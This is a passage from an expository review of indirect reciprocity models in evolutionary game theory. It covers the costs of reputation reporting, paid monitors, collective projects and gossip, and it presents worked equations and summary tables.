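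Other rivals can also exploit the tolerance. Under image scoring, a player who helps a random 93 per cent of recipients earns about 3.93, slightly more than the discriminators' 3.91, because observers overlook most of her refusals. Michel-Mata's team found that a mixture of tolerant and strict discriminators can keep such players out.

When players in this model could differ in how many acts they observed, the population usually settled on two, or on the smallest available number above two, even though observing itself did not reduce a player's payoff. Better-informed observers form more favourable opinions, which lets less-informed players occasionally refuse to help without losing their reputations.

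### Acting on other people's opinions

A donor can also set aside her own opinion and do what others expect of her. Krellner and Han (2022) call this pleasing in *Pleasing Enhances Indirect Reciprocity-Based Cooperation Under Private Assessment*. Suppose everyone uses stern judging and Ann regards Ben as bad, but three quarters of the others regard him as good. Three quarters of them will then approve if she helps him, but only a quarter if she refuses. If a good reputation with everyone is worth 5, helping takes 1 from her payoff and adds 2.5 through her better reputation.

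Krellner and Han found that most strategies could overcome the problems of private assessment through pleasing. Donors needed to consider only a few other people's opinions, and pleasing worked even at an extra cost. Krellner and Han also tested a wider range of conditions than earlier modellers and found that some of the leading eight sustain a fair amount of cooperation without pleasing.

Pleasing does more to limit the damage from disagreement than to remove the disagreement itself. In the example, a quarter of observers still think Ann did wrong. She also has to work out what others think of Ben or go to the trouble of asking them. And if she has seen Ben cheat but most people haven't, she ignores her own evidence, which is better than theirs.

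### Judging the recipient as well as the donor

In most models, an act changes only the donor's reputation. Yukari Jessica Tham, a social psychologist at Kobe University, and her colleagues let it change the recipient's too in *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment* (2026). Under their most effective rule for recipients, called recipient image scoring, observers regard anyone who receives help as good and anyone who doesn't as bad, whatever they thought of that person before. They judge the donor by a separate rule, such as stern judging.

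The idea is that a donor's act reveals her opinion of the recipient. If Carl sees Ann help Ben, he learns, without anyone telling him, that Ann thinks well of Ben.

Suppose 70 per cent of people regard Ben as good, and everyone watches the next time he is the recipient. With probability 0.7, the donor regards him as good, so she helps him, and everyone then regards him as good. With probability 0.3, she regards him as bad and refuses, and everyone then regards him as bad. On average, the share of people who regard Ben as good is still 70 per cent, but people now agree about him.

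This can rescue stern judging. Let s be the chance that two people both regard a third as good, and suppose that everyone watches every act and nobody makes mistakes. A turn as recipient leaves the average h unchanged and raises s to h, since everyone then has the same opinion. After a turn as donor, an observer regards the donor as good if the two of them agreed about the recipient, which has probability 1 − 2h + 2s. Two observers both regard her as good if all three agreed, which has probability 1 − 3h + 3s. Each person is donor and recipient equally often, so

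h = ½h + ½(1 − 2h + 2s),

s = ½h + ½(1 − 3h + 3s).

The only solution is h = s = 1, so everyone regards everyone as good. If observers assign the wrong label to both donors and recipients 2 per cent of the time, h is about 0.89. Opinion synchronization, h_G = s/h, is about 0.96, well above the roughly 0.6 required for stern judging to resist defectors when b = 5 and c = 1. Without recipient image scoring, both h and h_G would be 0.5.

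Tham's team used the supercomputer Fugaku to search for other norms of this kind. A norm specifies whether to help in each of four situations, and how to judge the donor and the recipient after the donor helps or refuses. This makes 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 yes-or-no choices and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. The search found 61 norms that were evolutionarily stable and highly cooperative under private assessment. All 61 change the recipient's reputation in some way, so they don't include any of the leading eight in their original form, which judge only the donor.

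An earlier search suggests that the benefit depends on opinions being private. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, examined the same combinations under public assessment and found 2,944 that were stable and fully cooperative when errors were rare. The combinations that corrected errors best did the opposite of recipient image scoring. When a good donor refused a bad recipient, the recipient became good again, so one refusal was enough to end the punishment.

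Such leniency makes a good reputation less valuable. A good recipient receives b and a bad one receives nothing, but both are good afterwards. Donors can earn a good label by helping, whatever their current reputation. The long-run advantage of being good is therefore V = ½b, and cooperation is stable only if b > 2c. Under recipient image scoring, a refused player stays bad, so V remains b when opinions are public and errors are rare. Combining this rule with any of the leading eight is stable whenever b > c.

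Recipient image scoring helps settle disagreements, but it makes accidents worse when everyone already agrees. If Ann means to help Ben and fails, observers regard both of them as bad, even though Ben did nothing. By Murase and Hilbe's formula, her failure leads to two further refusals on average, compared with one under the original leading eight.

Tham warns that the same tendency could contribute to bullying and exclusion, if people treat someone badly simply because they see others doing so. In the calculation above, 70 per cent of people regard Ben as good, but one donor from the other 30 per cent can turn all of them against him by refusing to help him once. Under ordinary private assessment, they would go on helping him. Here they refuse him too, and each refusal confirms his bad reputation until he has a chance to help someone, even if the donor who started it also loses her reputation.

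Tham says it is an open question whether people judge recipients in this way. Murase and Hilbe cite experimental evidence that people sympathise with the victims of defectors, which suggests the opposite. Both reactions are plausible, and an observer's reaction may depend on whether they trust the donor's reasons, which recipient image scoring ignores.

### Combining reputation with personal experience

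Direct reciprocity doesn't depend on agreement. If Ben has refused to help Ann, she can refuse him next time whether or not anyone else thinks badly of him. Some modellers have combined direct reciprocity with reputation, and *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) extends this work beyond the donation game.

*A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026) divides a large population into small neighbourhoods. People remember what each neighbour last did to anyone in the neighbourhood, but they know strangers only by reputation. Observers judge everyone by image scoring. A strategy that plays Tit For Tat with neighbours and discriminates among strangers can resist both ALLC and ALLD, which discriminating alone can't do under this rule. This requires small neighbourhoods and a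 suitable balance between encounters with neighbours and with strangers.

A neighbour's behaviour may conflict with her reputation. Kawakatsu's team found that cooperation was highest when people overlooked whichever of the two was unfavourable, and that forgiving bad behaviour in the neighbourhood usually mattered more than forgiving a bad reputation. This resembles looking twice and forgiving once. If each source independently makes a cooperative neighbour look bad 10 per cent of the time, people who require both to be favourable will refuse to cooperate with her 19 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for people who require only one. In some conditions, these forgiving strategies could also resist strategies that always cooperate (ALLC) or always defect (ALLD).

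The model assumes that reputations are public, so it doesn't show whether personal experience can make up for private disagreement. Personal experience can't help people who deal only with strangers.

### How the methods compare

Graded scores have the clearest advantage over ordinary labels, because Schmid's team tested them under the same conditions in which most of the leading eight had failed. The tests of the other methods are too different to rank those methods, and most included only a few rival strategies.

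| Method | What changes | Result | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment generosity | Observers forgive some bad acts | Under L1, time with ALLD rises from 65.8 to 78.6 per cent | Creates new disagreements |
| Action generosity | Donors help some bad recipients | L7's share of the time rises from 24.3 to 27.4 per cent; L1 and L2 do worse | Defectors receive more help |
| Graded scores | One act moves a score by one point | L1, L2 and L7 prevail over 80 per cent of the time, L8 almost 70 | Slower to identify defectors |
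| Look twice, forgive once | One good act out of two is enough | Intended help in over 99.8 per cent of encounters | Needs two observations; cannot displace defectors under stern judging when rare |
| Pleasing | Donors act on others' opinions | More cooperation under most strategies | Donors must learn what others think |
| Recipient image scoring | Receiving help makes a person good, and being refused makes them bad | Most effective recipient rule in a search where all 61 successful norms judged recipients too | Innocent people can lose their reputation with everyone |
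| Adding personal experience | Donors also use what neighbours have done | Resists ALLC and ALLD under image scoring | Needs small neighbourhoods; tested with public reputations only |

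## Who pays for observation: the free-rider problem and its remedies

Checking two of a person's acts takes longer than checking one, and asking other people what they think of a recipient takes longer still. Most models ignore this effort by setting k, the cost of observing or reporting, to zero. In practice there are two separate costs. An observer bears one when she watches an act and reports it to everyone. A donor bears the other when she finds out about a recipient before deciding whether to help. The donor benefits from what she learns, whereas the observer's report mainly benefits other people.

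### Why observers stop reporting

*Indirect reciprocity is sensitive to costs of information transfer* (Suzuki and Kimura, 2013) models an infinitely large population in which an observer decides, after each act, whether to pay a cost k to update the donor's public reputation. Everyone uses the same assessment rule, which can be of any order up to the third.

Suppose a player earns π per round from the donation games and reports a share r of the acts she observes. Her total payoff is then

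π − kr.

A player's reporting doesn't change π, because others judge her only by what she does as a donor, and the population is so large that her own reports don't noticeably affect how people treat her. Of two players who treat recipients the same way, the one who reports less therefore earns more. With k = 0.05, if one reports everything and the other reports nothing, the first earns 0.05 less per round. This holds for any norm and any benefit or cost of helping. Reporting dies out, and once nobody reports, helping no longer earns a good reputation.

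Suzuki and Kimura compare this to a familiar problem with punishment. Punishing defectors lowers the punisher's own payoff, so cooperators who don't punish do better than those who do. The punishers disappear, and the defectors then take over. Economists and biologists call people who benefit from such a system without helping to maintain it second-order free riders. In indirect reciprocity, a second-order free rider can be a good discriminator who relies on other people's reports.

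Suzuki and Kimura also simulated a population of 200 players with scores from −5 to +5. Each round involved a donor, a recipient and an observer, and 5 per cent of intended help failed. Without a reporting cost, cooperation became more common when the cost of helping was low and when players played more rounds. When reporting cost 10 per cent, or even 1 per cent, of the benefit of help, cooperation did not evolve under image scoring, simple standing or stern judging. It also did not evolve when the recipient, instead of the observer, bore the cost of the report.

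The way players reproduced in these simulations may have made small costs especially damaging. The program compared pairs of players and let the one with the higher payoff reproduce, so a cost of 0.01 decided the outcome whenever the two would otherwise have earned the same. In a model where small payoff differences matter less, reporting might disappear much more slowly, though the equation implies that it would still disappear.

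One remedy is to give observers a reputation for reporting. Suzuki and Kimura tried this by adding a second-order observer, who could pay to raise the first observer's score for reporting or lower it for staying silent. Cooperation evolved only if this second report was free. Otherwise, players who did not report on observers earned more than those who did, so the free-rider problem recurred among second-order observers.

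People sometimes disapprove of those who fail to enforce a norm. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, studied the Turkana of Kenya, who rely on informal punishment by peers to make people take part in dangerous warfare against other ethnic groups. When Mathew described imaginary cases to them, the Turkana wanted to punish both people who failed to punish offenders and people who punished irresponsibly. This suggests that a community can hold its enforcers to account without formal institutions. But disapproving of someone in a story takes no effort, so the evidence doesn't show who would make the effort to find out which real people had failed in their duty.

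Suzuki and Kimura's proof leaves open several ways to avoid the free-rider problem. If people who report live in the same groups or neighbourhoods, they benefit mostly from each other's reports, and their groups may do better than groups in which nobody reports. In a small population, people can see for themselves how others behave. Reporting may also take less effort than it does in the models if people pass on information as gossip. Some people report even when it leaves them worse off. In an experiment by Rockenbach and Sadrieh, participants tended to share helpful information although they gained nothing from it.

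### What a lookup is worth

A donor will look up a recipient for her own use if the information is worth more to her than the cost k. Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, compares a donor's possible acts when opinions are public and the norm is second-order. Under these conditions a good label is worth b, which is enough to calculate the value of a lookup.

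Suppose everyone else is a discriminator, errors are rare and a share h of recipients are good. A donor who knows nothing about the recipient should help, because nearly everyone is good. Checking the recipient's reputation changes her decision only if he turns out to be bad, which has probability 1 − h.

- Under simple standing, she keeps her good label whether she helps a bad recipient or refuses him. Refusing saves her c, so the lookup is worth (1 − h)c.
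- Under stern judging, helping a bad recipient would cost her c and also lose her a good label worth b, so the lookup is worth (1 − h)(b + c).

With h = 0.98, b = 5 and c = 1, a lookup is worth 0.02 under simple standing and 0.12 under stern judging. A donor who helps without looking is an ALLC player, so discriminators earn more than a rare ALLC player by about the same amounts when observers assign 2 per cent of labels wrongly.

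If a lookup costs 0.05, or 1 per cent of the benefit of help, it is worth making under stern judging but not under simple standing. Under simple standing, players who always cooperate (ALLC) then earn more than discriminators who look everyone up, and can spread.

Checking is therefore least valuable when nearly everyone is good. If a tenth of recipients were bad and a good label were still worth b, a lookup would be worth 0.1 under simple standing and 0.6 under stern judging. If nobody were bad, it would be worth nothing. Members of a cooperative population thus have little reason to keep checking on each other. Once they stop, defectors can spread and checking becomes worthwhile again, but by then there may be too few discriminators to make defection unprofitable.

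Donors can reduce the cost of observation by checking only when the answer is likely to affect their decision. Participants in Swakman's experiment did this, asking most often about recipients with a mixed record.

Observers also have to look up the recipient's reputation to apply a second-order norm. Under simple standing, help always earns a good label, so an observer has to check the recipient only after a refusal, whereas under stern judging she has to check after every act. Stern judging therefore gives donors more reason to look people up, but it also takes observers more work to apply.

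### Recording only some acts

A community could put fewer resources into reporting by recording only some acts. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) compares two models with public opinions and very rare errors, and finds that whether partial recording weakens cooperation depends on what happens to people's reputations between recorded acts.

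In the first model, observers see an act with probability q. If nobody sees it, the donor keeps her previous label. For a second-order norm, V, the long-run advantage of being good, has one term more than before, because a donor now keeps her advantage if nobody sees what she does:

V = ½(b + V) + ½(1 − q)V, which gives V = b/q.

Helping a good recipient affects the donor's label with probability q, so the expected gain is q × b/q = b. The condition for helping is still b > c. For example, if observers see one act in five, a good label is worth 25 instead of 5, but a donor has only a one-in-five chance of earning it each time she helps. Kim and Murase show that the two effects also cancel out under third-order norms.

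In the second model, observers judge every act, but the recipient's reputation is available only with probability q. Otherwise, both the donor and the observers treat him as unknown. For everyone to cooperate, donors have to help unknown recipients, so a good reputation makes a difference only when it is available. Its expected benefit is therefore qb, and cooperation requires qb > c, the same condition that Nowak and Sigmund derived for image scoring.

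A reputation system could therefore record one act in five, and spend a fifth as much on reporting, without weakening the incentive to help, provided it kept each person's latest label available to donors. Recording fewer acts reduces the total cost but doesn't solve the free-rider problem, because an observer still earns more by leaving each report to someone else.

Recording too few acts causes other problems. If observers see one act in five, a player who has lost her good label needs an average of five turns as donor to be judged again. Kim and Murase point out that people who don't expect to stay that long may have no reason to cooperate. The result also fails under private assessment, because people who see fewer acts in common disagree more often.

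When reputations are hard to obtain, donors may be able to compensate by treating known offenders more harshly. Kim and Murase let donors give up some of their own payoff to harm bad recipients, instead of just refusing to help them. Suppose a donor gives up 0.5 to make the recipient lose 4. A bad player then loses 4 as well as missing out on help worth 5, so reputations need to be available only about 11 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent.

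Murase found a similar advantage when observers often mistake refusals for help. If they recognise only 15 per cent of refusals and assign 2 per cent of labels wrongly, ordinary discriminators are not stable with b = 5 and c = 1, but donors who punish bad recipients in this way are. Their average payoff is 3.83, slightly below the 3.92 that discriminators would earn if they were stable. Punishment reduces the average payoff only slightly because few people are labelled bad. When wrong labels are common, people punish each other so often that they can end up worse off than if nobody had helped. In both models, the norm can require donors to punish by assigning a bad label to those who don't, but someone still has to report what they did.

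### Refusing to help people who don't pay

The remedies for the reporting problem all make the help a person receives depend on whether they pay for information. The most direct remedy is a compulsory fee. In *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016), players can pay k into a central account at the start of each round, much as households pay for electricity or water. The account funds a single assessment system, which keeps a public list of reputations. Players who pay receive a "nice" mark, and those who don't receive a "nasty" one. Discriminators then help only recipients who are both good and nice.

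Sasaki and colleagues included four strategies: discriminators who pay, discriminators who don't, and ALLC and ALLD players, who don't pay either. Without the extra mark, both kinds of discriminator have the same reputation, so those who don't pay earn k more and displace those who do. With the mark, discriminators don't help anyone who avoids the fee.

The condition for stability follows from the payoffs under simple standing or stern judging. Suppose everyone is a paying discriminator and intended help fails with probability μ. The share of good labels then satisfies

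h = (1 − μ)h + (1 − h),

so h = 1/(1 + μ). Each player gives and receives help with probability (1 − μ)h and earns b − c each time, but pays k. A defector who avoids the fee gets no help and gives none, so he earns nothing. Paying is stable if

(b − c)(1 − μ)/(1 + μ) > k.

With b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.02, the fee could be as high as 3.84, almost four times the cost of helping, because a person who refuses to pay loses all help from others. Under Suzuki and Kimura's assumptions, by contrast, a cost of 0.05 was enough to prevent cooperation.

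Sasaki and colleagues illustrated the result with b = 1.5, c = 1, μ = 0.01 and k = 0.3 under simple standing. At these values, the fee is three fifths of the net benefit of an act of help. Even so, paying discriminators took over from about 61.5 per cent of all possible starting mixtures of the four strategies. From the rest, the population ended up without cooperation, because people who pay for a reputation system get little in return when hardly anyone else uses it.

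In this scheme, whoever runs the account checks who has paid. This is probably much easier than watching what people do, because it requires no knowledge of their behaviour. Sasaki and colleagues assume at first that these checks are perfect, but report that occasional errors don't change the main result. They also assume that the operator is honest and spends the money on observation, so the scheme avoids the endless series of observers only if people can trust a central institution.

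The habit of refusing non-payers can also disappear. Once everyone pays, nobody meets a non-payer, so a discriminator who would overlook non-payment earns as much as the others. Such players can spread by chance until avoiding the fee is safe again. Preliminary results by Sasaki's team suggest that occasional errors in the payment stage prevent this, because discriminators then regularly meet people with a nasty mark and save c by refusing them.

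### Helping only recipients who will report

Recipients know how donors treated them, so asking them to report removes the cost of watching. Online marketplaces do this when they ask buyers to review sellers. Suzuki and Kimura's simulations showed that recipients, too, stop reporting if it costs them anything. Santos, Pacheco and Santos obtained the opposite result in *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building* (2018) by changing one assumption so that a donor can anticipate whether the recipient will report her.

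Helping Ben can earn Ann a good reputation if he always reports, but it gains her nothing if he never does, because nobody will find out. Ann therefore has a selfish reason to help only reporters, which gives Ben a selfish reason to become one. With b = 5 and k = 0.1, reporting lowers his payoff by 0.1 and can bring him help worth 5. Nobody has to give up any payoff to punish silent recipients.

Santos and colleagues simulated 50 players with c = 1. A strategy specified whether to help each of four types of recipient (good or bad, reporting or silent) and whether to report, which gives 2⁵ = 32 strategies. They tested all 16 second-order assessment rules. Stern judging produced the most cooperation, followed by simple standing and its mirror image, which swaps the labels good and bad. Cooperation never exceeded 20 per cent under image scoring or shunning. Under stern judging, some cooperation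 survived even when a report cost a fifth as much as helping and donors wrongly predicted whether the recipient would report in about one case in ten.

Most of the time, the population consisted of players who reported and who helped only good recipients they expected to report. Their most likely rivals also helped good recipients they expected to stay silent. When nearly everyone reports, a recipient who seems likely to stay silent may well be a reporter the donor has misjudged, and refusing to help him would damage the donor's reputation. Helping all good recipients therefore gives a slightly higher payoff. But if everyone does this, non-reporters get as much help as reporters, and reporting loses its advantage.

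Each donor has to check whether recipients pay for their reports, and the model lets her do this at no cost. Santos and colleagues suggest that websites could make the check easy by displaying the reviews each user has written. They leave open what happens if people write false reports, or appear willing to report and then don't. Displaying past reviews would help with the second problem, but a count of reviews doesn't show whether they are true.

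Robert Gazzale modelled a market in which sellers could see how often a buyer had left feedback, and later studied it in an experiment with Tapan Khopkar. A buyer known for leaving feedback can expect better service, since sellers want to avoid a bad review. The reviewer therefore gets something in return for the effort, as in the model of Santos and colleagues.

### Paying professional monitors

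Gathering information takes much more effort than copying it, so a few specialists can observe for everyone. Suppose each of 100 people acts as donor once per round. If they all watch for themselves, each has to observe about 100 acts. If they hire a monitor, 100 observations are enough for the whole group. Credit agencies and online marketplaces work roughly this way.

*Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (Nakamura and Dieckmann, 2016) models two competing monitors who sell reputations to discriminators for a fee. Players who always cooperate (ALLC) or always defect (ALLD) don't need the information and don't pay. Each monitor chooses its fee and the share of acts to observe, q. Observing more acts costs more, and observing all of them would be infinitely expensive. For the acts it doesn't observe, the monitor makes up a record at no cost. If 90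 per cent of people have a good reputation, for example, it gives the donor a good one with probability 0.9, whatever she did.

Monitors can save money by being dishonest, so competition has to make them observe. Occasionally, one monitor slightly changes its fee or the share of acts it observes. Clients vote for the monitor whose information earns them more. The less popular monitor then copies the other to avoid losing clients.

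With b = 10, c = 1 and 10 per cent of labels wrong, this process could create a working system even if the monitors observed nothing at first. Under both simple standing and stern judging, it succeeded when the population started as half discriminators and half defectors, but failed when only 30 per cent started as discriminators. Under image scoring, it failed even in a population made up only of discriminators. The process also worked only if clients responded to poor service by voting for the other monitor much faster than they gave up discriminating.

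Of the two successful norms, stern judging needed less competition between monitors and could support more expensive monitoring, while simple standing led to more cooperation and required monitors to observe fewer acts. Stern-judging monitors had to observe almost every act to keep disagreements between them from spreading. When monitors used different norms, those using stern judging beat those using simple standing, but could lose to those using image scoring if there were many defectors.

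The value of a lookup may partly explain why stern judging can support more expensive monitoring. A discriminator won't pay more for a lookup than it is worth to her. When b = 10, c = 1 and a tenth of recipients are bad, a lookup is worth 0.1 under simple standing and 1.1 under stern judging. These figures are approximate because the monitors sometimes disagree. They also imply that a monitor's success reduces its income, because clients will pay less for information when fewer people are bad.

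Nobody checks the monitors' records directly. Clients notice only that they earn less with a careless monitor, a test that takes little effort but isn't very precise. In the model, made-up records are random, so they make the information less useful to everyone. A monitor that took bribes to give a few defectors good reputations might do so little damage to each client that nobody noticed. Nakamura and Dieckmann mention such corruption but don't model it. Their clients also say which monitor they prefer but don't switch. If they did switch to the better monitor, one monitor might end up with all of the clients and no competition to keep it honest.

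### Can reputation sustain large collective projects?

Like many group projects, a reputation system benefits everyone, but individuals would rather leave the work to others. Some researchers think indirect reciprocity can make people contribute to all such projects. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) models groups of n people who first decide whether to contribute to a common project and then help each other over many periods. In each period, one randomly chosen person needs help, and each of the others can give up c so that this person gains b. Another period follows with probability w.

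The model's central strategy, called Shunner, is to contribute to the project and then help only people in good standing. Anyone who didn't contribute is in bad standing for life. A contributor who fails to help someone in good standing also loses her standing, but can recover it by helping later. Suppose contributing costs a person C, and intended help fails with probability μ. Once Shunners are common, defectors can't invade if

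[(n − 1)/n] × [(1 − μ)/(1 − w)] × (b − c)(1 − wμ) > C.

The left side is the lifetime value of mutual help. In one of Panchanathan and Boyd's examples, n = 100, b = 2, c = 1, w = 0.95 and μ = 0.05. The group lasts 20 periods on average, and mutual help is worth about 17.9, well above the cost of 5 for contributing. Contributing is therefore worthwhile for someone who would otherwise lose this help.

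Shunners punish offenders by refusing to help them, which saves c and doesn't damage their own standing. Shunners therefore earn more than people who contribute but help everyone. This advantage depends on occasional accidents, because without them no contributor would be in bad standing.

The condition doesn't depend on the project's benefit, so the threat of losing help can make people contribute to something useless, or even harmful, if the norm requires it. The model also doesn't explain how the norm begins. A few Shunners can't spread in a population whose members help each other but don't care who contributed to the project. The Shunners refuse to help the others, who regard this as unjustified and refuse to help them in return.

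Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that Panchanathan and Boyd had left out people who contribute to the project but later refuse to help anyone. In Fowler's simplified version of the model, cooperation broke down once such people appeared. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, also included such people but found that they could not invade if donors considered both a person's contributions and whether she had helped others. If donors considered only one of the two, defectors could eventually take over.

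The cost of information is a more serious problem for Panchanathan and Boyd's solution. They assume that everyone in the group knows everyone else's history, and they call this essential. Their model thus explains why people would refuse to help a known offender, but not why they would pay to find out who the offenders are. If a Shunner had to pay k to look up each person in need, she would save c only when that person turned out to be in bad standing, which would seldom happen in a cooperative group.

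Sasaki and colleagues in effect use Panchanathan and Boyd's idea to fund the information itself, by making the reputation system the common project that people contribute to. This is promising if checking who has contributed takes much less effort than observing how people treat each other.

Schnell and Muthukrishna raise a different objection, which applies even if information is free. People usually belong to several groups at once, and these compete for their contributions. Their model divides the population into several local groups. Each person can contribute to a local project, a global one or neither, and then exchanges help with members of her own local group. When there was only one kind of project, reputation sustained contributions to it, as Panchanathan and Boyd had found. When both were available, people tended to contribute to the local project, even if the global one was more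 productive.

One of Schnell and Muthukrishna's examples shows why. Each member of five local groups can pay 1 to contribute to either a global project or their own group's project. Each person gets back 3 if everyone contributes to the global project, and 2 if everyone contributes to their local one. If one group switches from the global project to its own, its members still receive four fifths of the global return, or 2.4, because the other groups keep contributing. They also receive 2 from their local project, for a total of 4.4. They continue to help each other because they all follow the same new norm. The other groups have the same reason to switch, and once they all do, everyone gets 2 instead of 3.

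A whole group that switches together gains if the local return is greater than the global return divided by the number of groups. In this example, the local return would need to exceed only 3/5 = 0.6, or 0.3 if there were ten groups. If only part of the group switches, its members lose help from neighbours who still favour the global project. By Schnell and Muthukrishna's formula, about 58 per cent of the group would have to switch together with five groups. They suggest that corruption and nepotism can spread this way, as people earn a good name among friends and relatives at the expense of society as a whole.

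In *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation* (2024), Gross, Méder and colleagues reply that this result depends on people exchanging help only within their local group. If people often need help from outsiders, they also need a good reputation with them, and outsiders benefit from the global project but not from the local one. In an experiment where participants frequently met members of other groups, they helped outsiders about as much as they helped members of their own group. Outsiders gave more help to people who had contributed to the global project than to those who had contributed locally.

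In *Reply to Gross et al.*, Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024) accept that frequent contact between groups would make global cooperation more stable. They maintain that people deal mostly with those they live and work with, and that Gross's model also favours local cooperation in that case. The two sides thus largely agree about the theory but disagree about how often people depend on outsiders. The experiment shows that people will reward global contributions when they meet outsiders often, but the experimenters set how often they met. Neither model includes the cost of observation, which would probably favour local projects further, since it is easier to find out what a neighbour has contributed than what a stranger has.

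## Gossip as a substitute for direct observation

People learn much of what they know about strangers from other people. Researchers usually define gossip as telling someone about a third person who is absent or doesn't know what is being said. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* points out that gossip is quicker than learning about people first-hand and carries less risk of being exploited.

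Gossip can support indirect reciprocity by solving two different problems, and one conversation may solve both. It can inform donors who did not see how a recipient behaved, and it can bring people who have already formed opinions of the recipient into agreement.

Gossip raises q, the share of acts that discriminators know about, which must exceed 0.2 under image scoring when b = 5 and c = 1. If discriminators see only one act in ten themselves, they must learn about just over a ninth of the rest through accurate gossip, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2.

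Even well-informed people may disagree about someone's reputation if they watched that person on different days. Using reputation to decide whom to help is advantageous only if such disagreements are uncommon.

### How gossip produces agreement

Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, study agreement separately from information. In their model, everyone has already judged everyone else at first hand before any gossip starts. It has three phases:

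1. **Games.** Every player meets every other player, once as donor and once as recipient. Intended help fails with probability μ.
2. **Private observation.** Each player judges each donor by a single act towards a randomly chosen recipient. She relies on her own opinion of that recipient, and assigns the wrong label with probability μ.
3. **Gossip.** Players adopt each other's opinions without seeing anything new.

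These phases repeat until the share of good opinions, h, settles. Only then do players copy more successful strategies.

Gossip takes one of two forms. In the first, players exchange opinions with random peers. In each round, everyone picks a random member of the group and adopts that person's opinion of Ben. In a group of N people, Ann and Carl pick the same person with probability 1/N, and then they agree. Otherwise they pick two different people, who are as likely to disagree as Ann and Carl were before. Each round therefore multiplies the chance of disagreement by 1 − 1/N. After T rounds, the chance that two people disagree about a third is approximately

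D = 2h(1 − h)e^(−τ), where τ = T/N.

In the second form, one randomly chosen person acts as the only source. Each of the others adopts her opinion of Ben with probability g, and otherwise keeps their own. Two people have both consulted her with probability g², and then they agree. This multiplies the chance of disagreement by 1 − g², so the two forms of gossip produce the same agreement when

τ = −ln(1 − g²).

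For example, τ = 1 corresponds to a g of about 0.8, but the effort involved is very different. In a group of 100, τ = 1 means 100 rounds in which each person adopts an opinion of Ben, or 10,000 exchanges about him alone. With a single source, about 80 consultations are enough.

Neither gossip among peers nor gossip from a single source makes opinions more accurate. If 70 of 100 people regard Ben as good and peers gossip endlessly, there is a 70 per cent chance that everyone will come to regard him as good and a 30 per cent chance that everyone will come to regard him as bad. A single source also has a 30 per cent chance of regarding him as bad, and everyone who consults her will then do the same.

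### From private to public assessment

Murase and Hilbe write the same result in terms of h_G, the chance that one person regards Ben as good if another does:

1 − h_G = (1 − h)e^(−τ).

Without gossip, τ is 0 and h_G equals h, so opinions are independent. As τ grows without limit, h_G approaches 1, which corresponds to public assessment. The table shows the cases in between for a population of discriminators who use stern judging. Its values are calculated from the equations of Kawakatsu and colleagues, with b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.02 for both kinds of error.

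| Gossip, τ | Rounds in a group of 100 | Equivalent chance of consulting one source, g | Chance that two people disagree | Share of good opinions, h | Can discriminators resist defectors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | no |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.31 | 45% | 55% | no |
| 0.4 | 40 | 0.57 | 28% | 70% | yes |
| 1 | 100 | 0.80 | 7% | 90% | yes |
| 3 | 300 | 0.97 | 0.4% | 96% | yes |
| endless | endless | 1 | 0% | 96% | yes |

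### How much gossip is enough?

To find the minimum under stern judging, consider a single defector among discriminators. He refuses everyone. Observers who regard the recipient as bad approve, apart from mistakes, and those who regard the recipient as good disapprove. The share of people who think well of him is therefore

0.02h + 0.98(1 − h) = 0.98 − 0.96h.

He receives help from these people and never gives any, while discriminators help each other with probability h and earn b − c each time. Failed help reduces both payoffs by the same proportion. He does worse than they do if

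5(0.98 − 0.96h) < 4h,

or h > 0.557. Without gossip h is only 0.5, but it rises as disagreement falls. With these error rates,

h = 0.98 − 0.02h − 0.94D.

Gossip reduces D and so raises h, which passes 0.557 when τ reaches about 0.118. In a group of 100, this value of τ corresponds to about 12 rounds of gossip for every round of private observation, or a one-in-three chance of consulting a single source.

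The general formula is

τ* = ln{ [2((1 − μ)b − c) / (2(1 − μ)b − c)] × [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μ)b / ((1 − 2μ)(1 − μ)b − c)] }.

Discriminators are stable if τ > τ* and (1 − 2μ)(1 − μ)b > c. The second condition also applies under public assessment, so gossip can't make cooperation stable where public assessment would not.

The minimum falls as the benefit b rises but never reaches zero. With μ = 0.02, it is 0.34 when b is twice the cost and 0.06 when b is ten times the cost. More frequent errors increase it; when both error rates are 10 per cent, it is 0.19 at b = 5. Random mistakes in passing on opinions also increase it.

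Kawakatsu and colleagues tested stern judging only against players who always cooperate (ALLC) or always defect (ALLD). Murase and Hilbe obtained the same minimum and showed that, above it, discriminators resist invasion by players with any other action rule, including those who help at random.

The next table applies the equations to the four common assessment rules, with b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.02.

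| Assessment rule | Gossip needed to resist ALLD | Gossip needed to resist ALLC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | none | 1.50 |
| Stern judging | 0.12 | none |
| Shunning | 0.21 | none |
| Image scoring | none | no amount is enough |

The simple standing norm keeps defectors out without gossip. Unconditional cooperators (ALLC) can invade if τ is below 1.5, but they then coexist with discriminators, and cooperation continues.

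Under shunning, cooperation can be stable but rare. With just enough gossip for stability, only 2.5 per cent of opinions are good, so discriminators almost never help. Even endless gossip raises the share of good opinions only to 34 per cent. Gossip of this kind has no effect under image scoring, because an observer's judgement of a donor doesn't depend on her opinion of the recipient.

### Large and divided groups

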